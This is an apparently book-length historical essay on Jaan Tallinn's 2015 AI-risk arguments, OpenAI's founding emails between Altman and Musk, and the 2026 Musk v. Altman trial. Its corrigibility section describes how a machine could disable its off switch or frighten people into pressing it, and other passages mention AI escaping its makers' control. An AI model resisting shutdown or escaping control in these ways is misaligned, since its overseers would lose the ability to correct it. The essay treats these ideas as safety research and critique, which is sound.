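Russell's general point is that when a goal leaves some variables unconstrained, a system pursuing it will probably push them to extreme values that are bad for people. But a system only pushes the variables that help it reach the goal. The car's goal leaves the volume of the radio unconstrained too, but the program has no reason to turn it up, because the volume doesn't affect the time of arrival. A car has few variables that help, and engineers can find most of them by testing. A machine powerful enough to use almost anything would have many more, so the argument is stronger for more powerful machines.

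Tallinn concludes that people must increase the abilities of intelligent systems and learn to constrain their behavior "in concert". This is milder than Altman's conclusion. Tallinn asks AI researchers to add to their work, and most of them could accept that without believing that extinction was likely.

### The doomsayers and the report on the burning sky

Tallinn also asked people who worked on existential risk to write more code and formal models, so that nobody could mistake their ideas for "post-modernist babbling". He asked AI researchers to retire about a dozen bad arguments, and he publicly rebutted one of them.

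This was the argument that people have always predicted the end of the world to get attention, so nobody need listen when they predict it of AI. Tallinn mentions in passing that the argument contains a basic error about observers. Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction, so survivors will always find that every past prediction failed, whether the danger was large or small.

His main reply is that the argument groups religious cranks with careful scientists. As an example of the scientists' work, he cites LA-602, a report by physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller on whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. He calls it the first research project on existential risk.

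Tallinn then says he could make the case that anyone who uses the argument against a scientist "kills a thousand children" by making catastrophe more likely. There are about two billion children in the world, so for that to be true on average, each use would have to raise the chance of extinction by one in two million. A million uses would raise it by 50 percentage points. Tallinn gives no evidence for the figure, which is better taken as a provocation than as an estimate.

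In Puerto Rico, Tallinn dated LA-602 to six months before the first nuclear test. He gave the same date in the Edge conversation and in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (Tallinn, 2015), his answer to the annual question. The date is wrong. The test took place on 16 July 1945, according to the official account from the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory, and LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, almost thirteen months later. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates the report to April 1946, still nine months after the test. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) also places the report some six months before the test.

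But the physicists had done the calculations before the test. Teller raised the possibility in 1942, and Konopinski worked on it at Los Alamos. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the physicist Hans Bethe, who recalled in 1991 that Konopinski had shown it to be "incredibly impossible". Further calculations gave the same result, and the test went ahead. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* likewise treats the 1946 report as a summary of the calculations. Tallinn is therefore right that scientists checked whether their invention would destroy the world before they tried it, but he has the wrong document, because LA-602 had not yet been written.

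The report compares how fast air heated by a bomb might gain energy from the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. A fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses, so the physicists divided the losses by the gains and called the result the safety factor. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they assumed the more dangerous value. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature. It fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, but the bombs they were considering could not heat a large enough volume of air to anywhere near that temperature.

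They were less certain than Bethe's phrase suggests. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that they left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way, and that they thought more work highly desirable. The same paper repeats a story that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to some 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

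LA-602 is a good answer to people who think only cranks study the end of the world. It offers little evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because the physicists found their fear almost certainly unfounded. They could work this out because they knew how hot air radiates and roughly how nuclei react. In 2015 nobody had comparable equations for a machine more intelligent than people, so nobody could calculate a safety factor for one. Tallinn wanted more reports like LA-602, but the research needed to write one about AI had barely begun.

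### The rocket and the monster

Tallinn ends the talk by comparing AI to a rocket. At launch, engineers should maximize acceleration, but to avoid a catastrophe they should gradually make steering their main concern. The comparison suited an audience of people who build AI, since it praises their work so far. It is a little at odds with his earlier statement that people should develop ability and control together. It also works only if the crew know how far they have flown. If Altman was right that nobody can tell how close SMI is, the crew can't know when to start steering, and it would be safer to start early.

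AI also has many groups developing it, and Tallinn says that steering it is a problem of coordination. He recommends *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Siskind. Siskind uses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as a name for situations in which everyone follows their own incentives and ends up worse off.

Two competing laboratories could easily get into such a situation. Suppose each can be careful or rush. If both are careful, each gains 3. If both rush, each gains 1. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the careful one gains nothing. Each laboratory therefore does better by rushing, since it gains 4 instead of 3 if the other is careful and 1 instead of 0 if the other rushes. So both rush and gain 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would gain if both were careful. This can happen even if neither is greedy or stupid, and explaining the danger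 to them won't help unless it changes these gains.

People usually escape from such situations by making an agreement that someone can enforce. If a government fined each laboratory 2 for rushing, rushing would bring 2 or −1, and both laboratories would do better to be careful. But Tallinn tells the same audience that politics is "a very blunt instrument" whose side effects usually outweigh its intended effects. He wants extreme care, consensus, and only those policies whose side effects are predictably good. He may be right about politics, but his remedy relies on persuasion, and such problems normally need enforcement.

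### Gorillas, markets and the off switch

In the Edge conversation, Tallinn covers some of the same topics and adds three arguments. The first compares people to gorillas. Tallinn says that humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, not their speed or their hands, and that nobody should want to end up like gorillas, sharing an environment with a more intelligent species. He had used the comparison in Sydney, where he said that gorillas would go extinct because people were turning forests into cities, not because anyone was conspiring against them, according to Estonian World's *Rise of The Machines*.

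The gorilla example illustrates indifference better than Altman's hand-washing, because gorillas are in danger from a species that mostly bears them no ill will. But some people care about gorillas and protect them, which an entirely indifferent machine would not do for us. Gorillas also had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people will design the first SMI. Tallinn's whole case for safety research depends on that difference.

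Tallinn's second argument is that technology has mostly been good because customers reward companies for making things that people value. He expects this to stop working once a technology is powerful enough, or when people develop it outside the market, for example in the military. He is generous to markets here, since a factory's customers may be happy with its products while its neighbors breathe the smoke. But he is right that the correction comes after the harm, when people have been hurt and sales fall, and extinction would leave no customers to make that correction.

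His third argument is about *corrigibility*, whether a machine will let its makers correct it. Engineers usually build a version of something, see what is wrong with it, and build a better one. Tallinn says this fails with an autonomous system that can predict what its makers will do, because once the system works out that there is an off switch, it has a reason to disable the switch.

An obvious solution is to reward the machine for letting people switch it off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky, all on the Puerto Rico list, found in *Corrigibility* (2015) that the reward is hard to get right. Suppose a machine expects to score 10 points if it keeps working.

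- If it gets 5 points for being switched off, it will do better by protecting itself from the switch.
- If it gets 15 points, it will want people to press the switch, and it might frighten them into doing so.
- If it gets exactly 10 points, it has no reason to interfere in either direction. It also has no reason to keep the switch in working order, or to make sure that any new machine it builds has one.

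The designers would also have to keep adjusting the reward, because the score the machine expects from its work keeps changing. The third case is the most promising, but it produces a machine that is indifferent to correction, and the designers need one that helps them correct it. Tallinn at least raised the problem, which Altman's three rules leave out.

Still, Tallinn was calmer than Altman about the people building AI, perhaps because he had spent longer among them. He told Edge that he knew them to be well-meaning and honest. CSER described his approach to AI researchers as "conciliatory".

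### Persuading researchers or regulating them

The two men's arguments about danger differ mainly in emphasis. Their different audiences explain much of what else separates them. Altman wrote on a public blog and asked governments to act. In Puerto Rico, Tallinn spoke to the researchers whom new laws would regulate, a few days before the institute published an open letter that many of them had signed. A call for licensing and inspections might have alienated them. He warned them that reporters were eager to cover the subject and that public hysteria could destroy the trust between AI researchers and people who worked on safety.

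Tallinn's plan also had a practical advantage. In Part 2 of his essays, Altman asked for safeguards that nobody knew how to build, so a law requiring them would have had little to enforce. Research had to come before such a law, or at least alongside it, and Altman asked for research funding too. The weakness of Tallinn's plan is that it depends on laboratories' good will, so it does nothing about one that refuses to sign letters.

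Tallinn later moved some way toward Altman's position. In July 2019, in Palladium's *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, he said governments should prepare to regulate large concentrations of computers, as they regulate nuclear materials. A building full of processors is harder to hide than an algorithm, because it uses so much electricity that satellites can find it. Such buildings would have been something to look for in Altman's worldwide search for developers. Tallinn added that he was not yet asking for regulation.

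He still doubted that governments would be ready for powerful AI. If it was ten years away, he thought it "pretty much hopeless" to try to prepare them in time, but fifty or seventy years would allow slow improvements that few people would bother to resist. His median estimate for its arrival was in the 2040s, with more than a 1 percent chance that it would come within ten years.

By 2023 Tallinn was willing to support a blunt restriction on AI development. That March he signed an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't. This went further than Altman's 2015 proposals, none of which would have stopped development altogether.

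### Investing in order to be heard

Tallinn's other method, which he calls "invest-to-be-heard", was to invest in AI startups so that he could hang around in their kitchens and talk about safety to anyone who would listen. He approached Hassabis after a conference talk in early 2011, and the conversation led to an investment in DeepMind and a seat on its board. He later did the same on a smaller scale with Vicarious, another AI company.

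Tallinn's position was uncomfortable at times. Over lunch, Hassabis showed him a video of DeepMind's Atari program playing *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The program had discovered that it could send the ball behind the wall. Tallinn admired the trick, but he also thought he was watching a toy version of how an AI disaster would begin, with an ability that nobody had expected. Altman cited DeepMind's Atari work as a sign of how fast the field was moving.

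The objection to Tallinn's method is that startups spend investors' money on building AI whether or not they listen to the investors. An early investor may therefore speed up the arrival of the AI he fears. If an investment makes dangerous AI arrive a year sooner, and a year of safety research would have lowered the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, the investor's influence has to lower it by more than that, or he has done harm. Nobody knows either number, and investors who enjoy being involved will tend to overestimate how much their influence lowers the risk.

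In 2015 Tallinn answered that the method seemed to work. DeepMind and Vicarious had both signed the open letter, and DeepMind had helped organize the conference. Signing a letter requires almost nothing of a company, so DeepMind's help with the conference is better evidence. But DeepMind might have cared about safety without him. Shane Legg, one of its founders, had already discussed the danger of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis. And Google bought the company in January 2014, after which Tallinn, as a former investor, had much less say in what it did.

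In 2019, Tallinn told Palladium that DeepMind's safety researchers were very competent, but that the company had added them later. He thought OpenAI was in a much better position because people there had cared about safety from the start. He had heard that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had no safety researchers at all.

That may help explain his next large investment. In 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and others had just left OpenAI to start, with safety as their stated purpose. These founders already believed that AI was dangerous. But the objection is harder to answer here than in DeepMind's case, because an investor who leads a company's first big round can't say as easily as a small investor that the company would have found the money elsewhere. Anthropic also became another competitor in the race that Tallinn had described with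 his story of Moloch. In 2018 he had warned an audience that AI companies hoping to turn fundamental research into a commercial advantage are pursuing two conflicting aims.

Tallinn has conceded much of this. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that this was also proliferation. He praised Anthropic's caution but said he was not sure that it, or anyone, should be working with something so dangerous. This was an unusual remark from a leading investor in the company, and by then he supported a pause that would have applied to Anthropic too. Wanting a careful company in the race is consistent with wanting the race to stop, but his support for a pause suggests that he no longer expected voices inside the companies to be enough.

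Tallinn remained an investor and a campaigner. The physicist Steve Hsu has interviewed him more than once for the podcast Manifold, and on one occasion introduced him as possibly "the world's greatest AI investor". The notes to the episode *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (May 2026) described him as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic who uses his wealth to reduce the risk from AI.

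## From the essays to the founding of OpenAI, February to December 2015

Altman published part 1 on 25 February 2015, and OpenAI launched on 11 December. Emails between him and Musk document much of the time in between. They became public through the lawsuits that Musk brought against Altman and OpenAI in 2024, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles many of them online. The collection has gaps because each side picked out emails that helped its case. Nobody recorded what the two men said on the phone or over dinner, so accounts of those conversations come from people who recalled them later, some during a lawsuit.

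### The letter to the government

According to Musk's lawyers, Altman and Musk were in touch about regulation by early March 2015. In their August 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reprints, the lawyers wrote that Altman asked Musk to help him draft an open letter to the US government on the need to regulate AI, and that Musk agreed and the two men began approaching Musk's influential contacts for signatures. Part 2 came out between 1 and 6 March, so Altman seems to have pursued his proposals in private while publishing them on his blog.

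The lawyers were writing nine years later and wanted to show that Altman had courted Musk by pretending to share his fears. But Altman mentions "the regulation letter" in an email to Musk of 24 June 2015 without explaining what it was, so the two had very probably discussed it already, whoever first suggested it.

The lawyers are much less reliable on what became of the letter. They wrote that it appeared on 28 October 2015, which is the date on the Future of Life Institute's web page for *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). But Galef announced this open letter for the institute on 11 January, in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) has the same January date and lists Musk among the signatories. The open letter was therefore public weeks before Altman's alleged approach, and its signatories asked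 for research, not laws. The lawyers probably mistook it for the letter Altman had in mind.

### The email of 25 May

Altman proposed a laboratory to Musk in an email on the evening of 25 May. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court record. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI".

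Altman thought many of the top 50 or so researchers would join. The technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", and the people working on it would get startup-like pay if the project succeeded. He said they would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

This is the *"build it first" argument*, and it extends Altman's February claim that well-meaning people should stay technically ahead of the others. Now the well-meaning people would be his own recruits, and the others included Google. The argument holds only if the new project has a real chance of finishing before Google, and if it doesn't rush its rivals so much that the harm outweighs the benefit of a better winner. Altman's remark about the top 50 researchers bears on the project's chances, but he wrote nothing about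 the risk of rushing its rivals.

He also didn't explain why it would be bad for Google to win. Google had owned DeepMind for more than a year, and in later emails Musk repeatedly worried about what DeepMind would do if it won.

Altman named the project after the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. He kept the idea of a crash program that gathers the best scientists to beat a rival. But the US government owned what the Manhattan Project made, while Altman wanted a private organization to do the work and the world to own the result.

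Altman may have had a laboratory in mind for some weeks before he wrote to Musk. Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer of Stripe, was thinking of leaving, and Patrick Collison told him to ask Altman for advice. *My path to OpenAI*, Brockman's account, says Altman decided within five minutes that Brockman was ready to go. When Brockman mentioned AI, Altman said that "we've been thinking about spinning up an AI lab through YC". Brockman left Stripe a week or two after that conversation and announced his departure in May, so Altman probably said this before he wrote to Musk. Brockman was recalling the conversation about a year later, but he was not in a lawsuit at the time that might have influenced his account.

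### The plan of 24 June

A month after the first email, Altman sent Musk a five-point plan. The laboratory would try to build "the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power. Altman called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would begin work in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View.

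A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five men who had made their careers in technology would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman didn't say how the five would vote or who could replace them.

Altman did consider conflicts of interest. The person running the laboratory would probably not sit on the board, which would make it easier for the board to overrule the laboratory. In May he had proposed giving the researchers startup-like pay "if it works", but in June he wanted their financial gains to be "uncorrelated to what they build", so they would receive a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator's startups.

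Suppose a researcher owns 0.1 percent of a company that could earn $2 billion by releasing a system she thinks might be dangerous. She would make $2 million from the release. If she instead owned a small share of a few hundred unrelated startups, she would make nothing directly from it. This arrangement can't remove her wish to be famous or to be first, and Altman claimed only that it would eliminate "some of the conflict".

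Altman hoped Musk would visit about once a month to talk with the team. If Musk couldn't spare the time, his public support would still help with recruiting.

Altman's fifth point, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces, was about the regulation letter. He thought the right plan was to "wait for this to get going and then I can just release it". He would say that, now that they were building AI, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to release it without Musk's signature, and he suspected that more people would support it once it was out.

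Musk answered that night: "Agree on all."

Altman's last remark suggests that he and Musk had found it hard to get people to sign. He writes of releasing the letter, as if he already had at least a draft, which fits the account of early March. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, her guide to the trial exhibits for the technology site The Verge, instead took the passage to mean that the laboratory was going to write a letter.

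The plan also makes the October date in Musk's complaint even less likely. In October the laboratory had not been named, legally formed or publicly announced, so Altman would have been releasing the letter before the launch he had decided to wait for. There is no sign that he released it after the launch either. In March he had asked governments to start regulating immediately, but by late June he was willing to delay his own appeal to them until his laboratory was running.

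### Brockman's summer

Brockman spent the weeks after he left Stripe learning about neural networks. He asked two friends in the field, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, for advice and practiced on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning contests. In June Altman contacted him again to say that the Y Combinator project was going ahead. When Brockman asked what it was for, Altman said, "To build safe human-level AI." Brockman recalls deciding then that Altman was the right partner, because very few people had the audacity to state such a goal openly.

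About a month later, Altman arranged the dinner in Menlo Park that Amodei attended. Olah was there too, along with Musk, Ilya Sutskever, and Paul Christiano, a college friend of Brockman's who worked on AI. They talked about how far away human-level AI was, and then mostly about what kind of organization could best make it beneficial.

Brockman reports the conclusions that the organization had to be a nonprofit, so that nothing would compete with its mission, and that it had to work at the cutting edge of research. In support of the second, he cites the computer scientist Alan Kay's saying that the best way to predict the future is to invent it. An institute that only studied the safety of other people's systems would not have met this second condition. Brockman doesn't mention any of the guests arguing for such an institute, although several of them cared a great deal about safety.

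The diners then asked whether anyone could create such a laboratory from scratch when Google and Facebook already employed so many of the best researchers. They decided it was "not obviously impossible". Altman drove Brockman back to San Francisco, and Brockman volunteered to work on it full time.

### Who would hold the second key

Altman turned to money and control in October. By Field's account, he suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked whether Musk could donate another $30 million over five years. The $100 million figure is puzzling because a draft announcement from November gives a little over $100 million as the total from all funders. Altman hoped to have Gates "locked down next week". He didn't expect money from Mark Zuckerberg because Facebook had its own AI lab.

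He also proposed a Safety Board, which would start with him and Musk and might add three others over the following year. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, as in a missile silo where two people must turn their keys to launch a missile. Musk replied that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went "in the wrong direction".

On 20 November Altman set out a legal structure for a version of this. "YC AI" would be a nonprofit registered in Delaware, with Altman, Musk and Sutskever as directors, and the board would elect two outsiders. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The researchers' contracts would refer to this rule.

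This rule was a real safeguard, and it was more specific than anything in the essays about who would make the decision. But it was weaker than the June plan in one way. Altman had wanted in June to keep whoever ran the team off the board, whereas Sutskever, who was going to direct the research, would now vote on whether his own team's work was safe to release. The rule also covered only release, so it would not have applied to a machine that escaped its makers' control inside the laboratory, which was the accident Altman had described in March.

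Musk disliked the structure for other reasons. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator but supported by it, and he thought that paying people Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". Altman had chosen the stock to reduce conflicts of interest. Musk suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is the ordinary form of American company and can pay profits to shareholders.

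Musk soon came to prefer an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a tax-exempt charity. He proposed it in another November email, which mentions a call with Brockman and so apparently dates from a few days later. The charity might eventually bring in more money than it spent, but it would keep the surplus in reserve.

The order of these emails became important in the lawsuit. OpenAI published the C corp email to support its claim that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. The email is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2015, since he seems to have asked for a pure nonprofit within days. OpenAI has stronger evidence from 2017, when, by its account, he demanded majority ownership and absolute control of a for-profit version.

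### "YC AI" becomes OpenAI

Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the announcement on 22 November. A YC Research draft titled *Introducing YC AI* is still online. It describes the group as the first within YC Research, a nonprofit that Altman had just set up, with the long-term goal of building "beneficial AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities in every area. *Introducing YC AI* argues that AGI, like the International Space Station, should be something that humankind achieves together and the world owns.

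The draft mentions existential risk once, in brackets, at the end of a range of problems that starts with lost jobs. It describes a good future as one in which many separate AI systems work with many different people and don't try to control one another. The group would share its work freely, "at the researchers' discretion and with an exception for safety".

Brockman wanted the announcement to appeal to researchers, because he needed to hire them. Musk wanted the general public to root for the laboratory too, and thought the draft should be less about Y Combinator. He objected most strongly to the figure of $100 million, which he thought would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce a commitment of $1 billion instead, and promised to cover whatever the other funders didn't provide.

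Musk suggested the name Freemind because it conveyed the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman preferred Axon or a name related to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Musk thought a Turing name might work if people didn't connect it with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, because that sounded too much like replacing humans. The complaint credits Musk with the name they chose, OpenAI.

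In the same exchange, Musk explained that he was getting so involved because, if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief". He knew that helping to build AI would shock many people. This is the clearest private statement from 2015 of how fear led one of the founders to start a laboratory. Altman's closest equivalent is his email of 25 May, in which he gave the reason that nobody can stop AI anyway.

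On 8 December, Musk and Altman traded drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Musk reminded Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. In his draft, Musk warned against concentrating "the power of digital intelligence" and hoped it would evolve toward the future that humanity as a whole wanted. Altman shortened this and kept the warning about concentration. The same day, OpenAI became a Delaware nonprofit.

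Reports of the founding certificate differ. Musk's complaint quotes it as promising to fund AI research and to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Field describes a certificate whose purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", with a promise to distribute the technology but no mention of open source. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the same phrase about humanity, so Field's text is probably a later amended version. So in 2015 OpenAI promised openness in its legal documents as well as in interviews, though "when applicable" gave it considerable discretion.

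### The launch

On the morning of 11 December, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. He wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes". Altman said at 12:15 that he had. The announcement of OpenAI was due at 1:30.

The founding team had agreed to salaries of $175,000, plus shares in Y Combinator's startups. The day after the launch, Brockman and Altman raised the salaries to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore counteroffers. Some of them could still have earned far more. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, about $1.25 million a year, according to an email Brockman wrote two months later. The mission evidently mattered to the people who joined, as Altman and Musk had hoped.

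OpenAI's announcement described a nonprofit whose goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Sutskever was research director and Brockman chief technology officer. The seven other founding members included Zaremba, Andrej Karpathy and John Schulman. Altman and Musk, who were only advisers in the draft, had become co-chairs. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz, whom Altman had wanted on the board in June, were not among the founders or funders.

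| | Plan, 24 June | Draft, November | Announcement, 11 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Create the first general AI, for individual empowerment | Build beneficial AGI in the long term | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity |
| Institution | A foundation that five people govern | A group within YC Research | A separate nonprofit with two co-chairs |
| Money | No figure | More than $100 million | $1 billion |
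| Danger | Safety a "first-class requirement" | Existential risk, in brackets | Great damage to society if people build or use AI wrongly |
| Regulation | A letter, after the launch | No mention | No mention |

The public versions no longer mentioned regulation or the goal of being first. The announcement was meant to recruit researchers, so it was a poor place to ask the government to restrict their work. But Altman had said he was waiting for the launch.

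The billion dollars came from mostly the same funders as the $100 million in the draft. They included Altman, Musk, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Y Combinator's co-founder Jessica Livingston, and the companies Amazon and Infosys. OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money over the next few years.

Later exhibits show that the founders had arranged little of the billion dollars. In February 2016, according to techyes' *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, a copy of a later version of Field's list, Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years. Altman would give $10 million a year and other donors $5 million a year, for a total of $105 million, about the sum that Musk had thought too small to announce. OpenAI's tax return for 2016 lists total revenue of about $13 million. Musk contributed about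 $38 million over the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He had promised to make up any shortfall, but OpenAI didn't need a billion dollars in those years, and he left its board in 2018.

### How the founders explained themselves

The technology journalist Steven Levy interviewed Altman and Musk for the online magazine Backchannel, which published the conversation on the day OpenAI launched. Musk said that he and several friends had been looking for a way to make it more likely that AI would develop well. They chose a nonprofit because it would have no duty to maximize profits. Both men said that many AI systems would be safer than a few. Altman thought the worst case was a single system vastly more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it.

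Levy asked whether OpenAI's own technology might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, but said it would be open source, so everyone could use it, not only Google. Levy then asked what would happen if an evil person used it. Musk said they had debated that a lot. Altman answered that most people are good and together can contain the bad ones, and he expected many AI systems to do the same.

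This addresses the fear that one company or criminal will control AI. It does much less to reduce the danger from the indifferent machine described in part 1, because every copy of a system with a faulty goal has the same fault.

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might be very dangerous, and sent him a blog post by Scott Siskind, the author of *Meditations on Moloch*. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever summarized the post's argument in his reply. If AI at some point improves very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then OpenAI publishing everything would let an unscrupulous person with enough computers build the unsafe one first.

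Sutskever largely accepted this. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He explained that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup."

Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that everything OpenAI made would be available to everyone. The founders had privately planned exceptions since at least June, when Altman wrote of an ongoing conversation about what to make open source. Sutskever's email was therefore consistent with their plans, though it would have surprised Levy's readers.

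### What the trial added

Musk first sued in a California court in February 2024. His *Complaint* (2024) quotes Altman's sentence about the greatest threat to humanity as evidence that Altman had claimed to share Musk's concerns. Musk later dropped that case, then sued in federal court in August. The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026.

Many of the emails were public before the trial. The exhibits that Field describes include the October exchange about the Safety Board and the email in which Musk suggested "Freemind". Musk has a larger part in shaping OpenAI in these exhibits than in the emails of May and June. Altman made the first approach and wrote the first plan. By November Musk was setting the size of the pledge and pressing for independence from Y Combinator, and in December he drafted the opening of the announcement.

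That doesn't fit well with the complaint, in which Musk's lawyers wrote that Altman "feigned altruism" to get Musk's money. The emails show that Altman knew which worries would interest Musk, and he may have chosen his words accordingly, but they don't show that he was pretending.

Musk told the jury on 28 April that AI "could kill us all", Fortune (2026) reported. He traced OpenAI's origin to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favors his own species. The 2015 emails don't mention the insult, but they are consistent with his testimony in showing that he and Altman wanted to keep Google from winning. Musk was, however, recalling events from more than ten years earlier while suing his former partner and running a rival AI company.

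The court did not decide who was right about 2015. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case. The Decoder (2026) noted that the jurors had answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit.

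The dispute about timing concerned later events. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI replied that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. The cutoff for the first of Musk's claims was August 2021, three years before he filed the federal suit. The jurors found that any harm to him had occurred before the cutoff.

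Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would struggle to win an appeal, according to Fortune (2026). Over the summer, IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) repeated that he planned to appeal, but the appeal in its headline is from a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. It is unclear whether he has appealed this result.

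## What Altman said about extinction and regulation after 2015

Altman repeated his warning in early June 2015, while he was privately planning a laboratory with Musk. In an interview on stage at Airbnb's Open Air conference, he said that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Weinberger, 2015, *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*).

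Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* quotes a slightly longer version, in which AI will "sort of" lead to the end of the world and the great companies will use "serious machine learning". Tom's Guide complains that people usually leave out the second half, about the companies, and reads the remark as an acknowledgment of tension rather than a forecast. The second half doesn't soften the first much, since the great companies still come before the end of the world. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, thought Altman was at least partly joking, which is more plausible.

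Taken literally, the remark goes well beyond part 1, where Altman ranked SMI as the greatest threat but did not call disaster likely. He gave no argument for the stronger claim.

He was more serious about the remedy. If he were President Obama, he said, he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to research on AI safety. At the time, the US government spent roughly $140 billion a year on all research and development. He had asked for safety funding in part 2 but named no sum. He also said he had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research. Galef (2015) highlighted this for the Future of Life Institute's readers on 6 June, in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*.

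Altman returned to the subject in a December 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He wrote that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, and that humans might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. The post repeats the passage on evolution in part 1 of the 2015 essays and the hope in part 2 that people and machines might merge.

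Altman's opinions became news after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In a January 2023 interview, he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". A month later, he wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that some people in the field thought the risks were fictitious, but that the company would operate "as if these risks are existential". This statement commits OpenAI to a way of behaving but does not give a probability of disaster.

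### The spring of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, though it is clear from part 1 that he did not. Altman accepted the suggestion and said he expected a significant effect on jobs but that the new ones would be better.

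Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry testifying beside Altman, told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not employment and that Altman had yet to name it. Blumenthal asked again. Altman said he feared that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and said "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He did not mention extinction, and his answer was much softer than the sentence Blumenthal had read to him.

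He was bolder on regulation. When Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. It would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and outside auditors would check that companies complied. In 2015 he had wanted companies to show regulators what their systems could do. Under the later proposal, a regulator that saw something alarming could also stop the company by withdrawing its license.

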